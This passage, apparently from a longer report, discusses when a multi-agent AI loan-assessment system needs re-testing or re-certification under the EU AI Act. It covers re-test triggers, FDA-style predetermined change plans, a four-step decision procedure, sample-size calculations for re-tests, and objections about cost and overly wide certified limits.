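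If the answer is no, the provider must still manage risks and monitor any system that the Act covers, and the deployer must still suspend the system if it is dangerous. Under Article 86, an applicant who believes that a refusal based on the system's output has harmed her rights can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. If the lender did not know that 30 documents were missing, its explanation would be false.

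An exempt lender has none of these duties under the Act. Its only reasons to act would be data protection law, lending law and its own policy.

### Comparing the triggers

The legal definition sets a minimum, and the lender can decide to test again much sooner. Six kinds of event could prompt a review:

| Trigger | Example in the loan system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A component changes | The provider retires a model version | Files can grow while every component stays the same |
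| A file exceeds a certified limit | 90 documents instead of 40 | Covers only limits that someone recorded |
| Monitors raise repeated alerts | Tool calls rise for files of the same size | A broken monitor raises none |
| An incident occurs | The lender refuses an applicant over a repaid debt | Comes after the harm, and may never come to light |
| The approval expires | A review every 12 months | Too slow for a sudden fault |
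| Agents interact differently | The report agent starts to rely on summaries instead of documents | Hard to say how much difference matters |

Changed components and exceeded limits are the best everyday triggers, because an ordinary program can check both before a file goes through. Alerts need a threshold, because most of the lender's 239 alerts in a normal month are false, and starting a review for each one would mean several reviews a day. The lender should count confirmed alerts and compare the total with those from previous months for files of similar size.

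EU law uses expiry dates, but not for loan systems. Under Article 44, a certificate from an outside assessment body lasts at most four years for uses listed in Annex III, after which the body must reassess the system. A loan system goes through internal control instead, so it receives no such certificate. Four years would in any case be a long interval for this lender, which would handle 480,000 files in that time.

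An annual review can also catch small changes that add up. Suppose the lender makes ten updates in a year and each raises the share of faulty reports by 0.3 percentage points. A test after each update would probably miss such a small rise, but together the updates raise the share from 2% to 5%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, and he acknowledges that this would add to the burden on companies. The lender would have to compare the current system with the one it originally certified, because a comparison with the previous version would show only the latest rise of 0.3 points.

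*Beyond Component Testing*, by Mirto and colleagues, argues that failures often arise from the way planners, memory, tools and agents work together, so evidence has to cover complete runs and providers have to refresh it after deployment. A change in these interactions is therefore a trigger for certifying again, because it can make the evidence about complete runs out of date even if each agent still passes its own tests.

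Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first system rates each patient's surgical risk, and its vendor recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two of the other systems use the rating, one to suggest doses of anaesthetic and the other to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Both may now receive ratings outside the range their vendors tested, so their performance could fall even though nobody has changed them and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

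The lender's position is easier because its four agents form one system that it can assess as a whole. It could track the share of documents that each agent passes on and the length of each hand-off. If the retrieval agent passed on 70% of documents during certification and now passes on 45% for files of the same size, the lender should repeat some complete runs even if the manifest matches.

### Planning changes in advance

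A provider that describes a planned change in its first assessment can avoid many disputes about whether the change was foreseen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formalises this for medical devices that use AI through predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks each brings. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Mirto and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI device software over its lifetime is still a non-binding draft.

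The FDA's plans have no legal force for loan systems, but the lender could copy the format. An entry in its plan might read: "Accept files of up to 90 documents after raising the listing, tool-call, search-time and context limits. Before release, process an agreed number of files with 41 to 90 documents and compare each report with a loan officer's list of decisive facts." An entry such as "the system may process larger files in future" would specify no test or limit, so an authority could reasonably doubt that the lender had foreseen the change.

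In Schnurr's hospital, the vendor's recalibration followed such a plan and still disturbed the other systems. Each entry in the plan should therefore require testing complete runs through every agent that uses the changed part's output.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a draft certification scheme for agents. A private certificate could not replace the conformity assessment, because the AI Act does not list such certificates among the grounds for presuming that a system complies. But the certificate could serve as evidence for a customer or an insurer.

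### A decision procedure

When one of the triggers occurs, the lender can work through four steps in order:

1. If the system may be producing harmful results now, or the lender has lost the means of checking, it suspends the affected use. It then continues with the next step before restarting.
2. If the first assessment did not foresee the change, and the change affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose, the lender carries out a full re-assessment.
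3. If the change touches a recorded component, limit or hand-off, the lender carries out a partial re-test of that part and of some complete runs.
4. Otherwise the system continues, and the lender records why.

Suspension comes first because it is quick and easy to reverse, while the legal analysis in the second step may take weeks. The lender can also limit the suspension, for example by sending large files to loan officers and letting the agents keep handling small ones.

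Four invented changes show how the steps work:

| Change | Deciding fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applications rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a month, with files of the same size | Each file runs separately, and no recorded limit is near | Continue |
| The lender raises its limit to 90 documents, as its plan describes | The first assessment foresaw the change and named the test | Partial re-test |
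| An engineer finds that the size check has been off for a week | About 115 large files went through unchecked | Suspend for large files |
| A fifth agent approves small loans without a loan officer | The change removes human oversight, which the Act requires | Full re-assessment |

If the extra load in the first case slowed the search tool, the lender would have to re-test the search under that load. A slower search would cover fewer documents before reaching its time limit, and the lender would notice this in its record of why each search ended.

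In the second case, the lender avoids a full re-assessment under the second step only because of the plan. Without it, the lender would be rewriting its own conditions of use. The plan also covers new versions of the lending manual, which are a smaller change. The re-test for these consists of running the fixed test queries on the new index.

In the third case, loan officers have to reread the 115 files, including those where the lender has already sent a decision. The lender can end the suspension once it has repaired the check and confirmed that the check works on deliberately oversized files.

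The fourth case would also end an exemption under Article 111, since adding an agent that can approve loans is hard to describe as a minor design change. The lender would then need its first conformity assessment, covering the whole system.

### The size of a re-test

A re-test has to be large enough to notice a deterioration that matters. Suppose the lender tolerates minor errors, such as a misspelt employer's name, in 2% of reports. It counts each such report as a failed run and wants to know whether a new model version has raised the rate to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a version whose rate is still 2% (a one-sided 5% test), and it wants an 80% chance of rejecting one whose rate has risen to 5% (80% power). With *p*₀ for the old rate and *p*₁ for the new one, the usual formula for the number of runs is

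*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for 5% and 80%. Here the numerator is 0.230 + 0.184 = 0.414. Dividing by 0.03 gives 13.8, and squaring gives about 190 runs.

The formula treats the number of failures as if it didn't have to be a whole number, so it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when failures are few. With 190 runs, the lender has to reject the new version at eight or more failures to keep the risk of a wrong rejection below 5%. It would then detect a true failure rate of 5% only 74% of the time. With 230 runs and a threshold of nine failures, it would detect that rate 82% of the time.

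Smaller increases take far more runs to detect. The formula gives about 390 runs for an increase to 4% and about 1,400 for an increase to 3%. It also assumes the 2% is fixed, for example because the lender has written it into its policy. If the lender had to compare measurements of the old and new versions instead, it would need about 460 runs of each to detect an increase from 2% to 5%.

The lender already has 300 certification files with known answers, so it can re-test a model version on ordinary files without having a loan officer read them. It should keep some of these files away from its engineers, who might otherwise adjust prompts until the system answers those particular files correctly.

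A tolerance of 2% would be far too high for decisive omissions such as the bankruptcy. At the costs assumed earlier, having a loan officer read every large file is worthwhile unless fewer than one in 200 has such an omission. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the lender needs to check about 600 large files and find no decisive omissions. It should enter that number in its plan for files of 41 to 90 documents.

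### Objections about cost and wide limits

Companies can object that they update AI systems constantly and cannot afford to certify them again each time. Schnurr partly agrees, arguing that routine updates should generally stay outside the definition because companies may otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and they would benefit from that reading, but the incentive he describes is real. A lender that had to repeat the full certification after correcting a length limit might leave it uncorrected.

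Most re-tests can be much smaller than the original approval. Even after a substantial modification, the Blue Guide does not require a company to repeat tests or rewrite documents for unaffected aspects. But it is hard to tell which aspects are unaffected. If the retrieval agent starts to return longer passages, the analysis agent's history may grow long enough to be compacted, and a test of retrieval alone would miss that. Each partial test should therefore include a few dozen complete runs.

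Loan officers already do much of the work needed for the largest item in the lender's plan. They read about 500 oversized files a month, at a cost of 20,000 euros. The agents could process copies of the same files without releasing their reports, which would produce the 600 comparisons in about five weeks for little more than the price of the model calls. The result would be weaker if the officers had overlooked any decisive facts. If the test succeeded, the lender could save most of the 20,000 euros a month afterwards. Schnurr notes that the law is unclear about when testing a new version inside a live service counts as deploying it. This test probably avoids the problem because its reports would not influence any decision.

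A second objection is that the approach rewards providers for setting vague or generous limits. A provider that certified its system for files of "any size" would never exceed that limit, so it would never have to test again. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because a broad one reduces later work.

A wide limit does make the provider responsible for more failures. If its instructions allow up to 500 documents and the system drops a payslip from a file of 90, the customer has used the system correctly and the provider is responsible for the failure. But this deters a provider from setting a wide limit only if someone discovers such omissions.

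Outside review of the limits is a better safeguard, and the reviewer need not repeat the tests. A reviewer could ask how many test files were in each range and calculate what limits they support. A limit of 500 documents would fail this review if only three test files had more than 40. The reviewer would also need to know how the testers looked for missing documents.

The Act does not require such a reviewer for loan systems, because internal control involves nobody from outside. Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation, but are more likely to do so after a complaint than before release. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend assessment by outside bodies to loan systems and most other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether those bodies have enough capacity. Until it does, customers are in the best position to insist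 on a review. A lender that buys its system can refuse to sign without the table of test files, and one that builds its own can give the review to auditors who had no part in the design.
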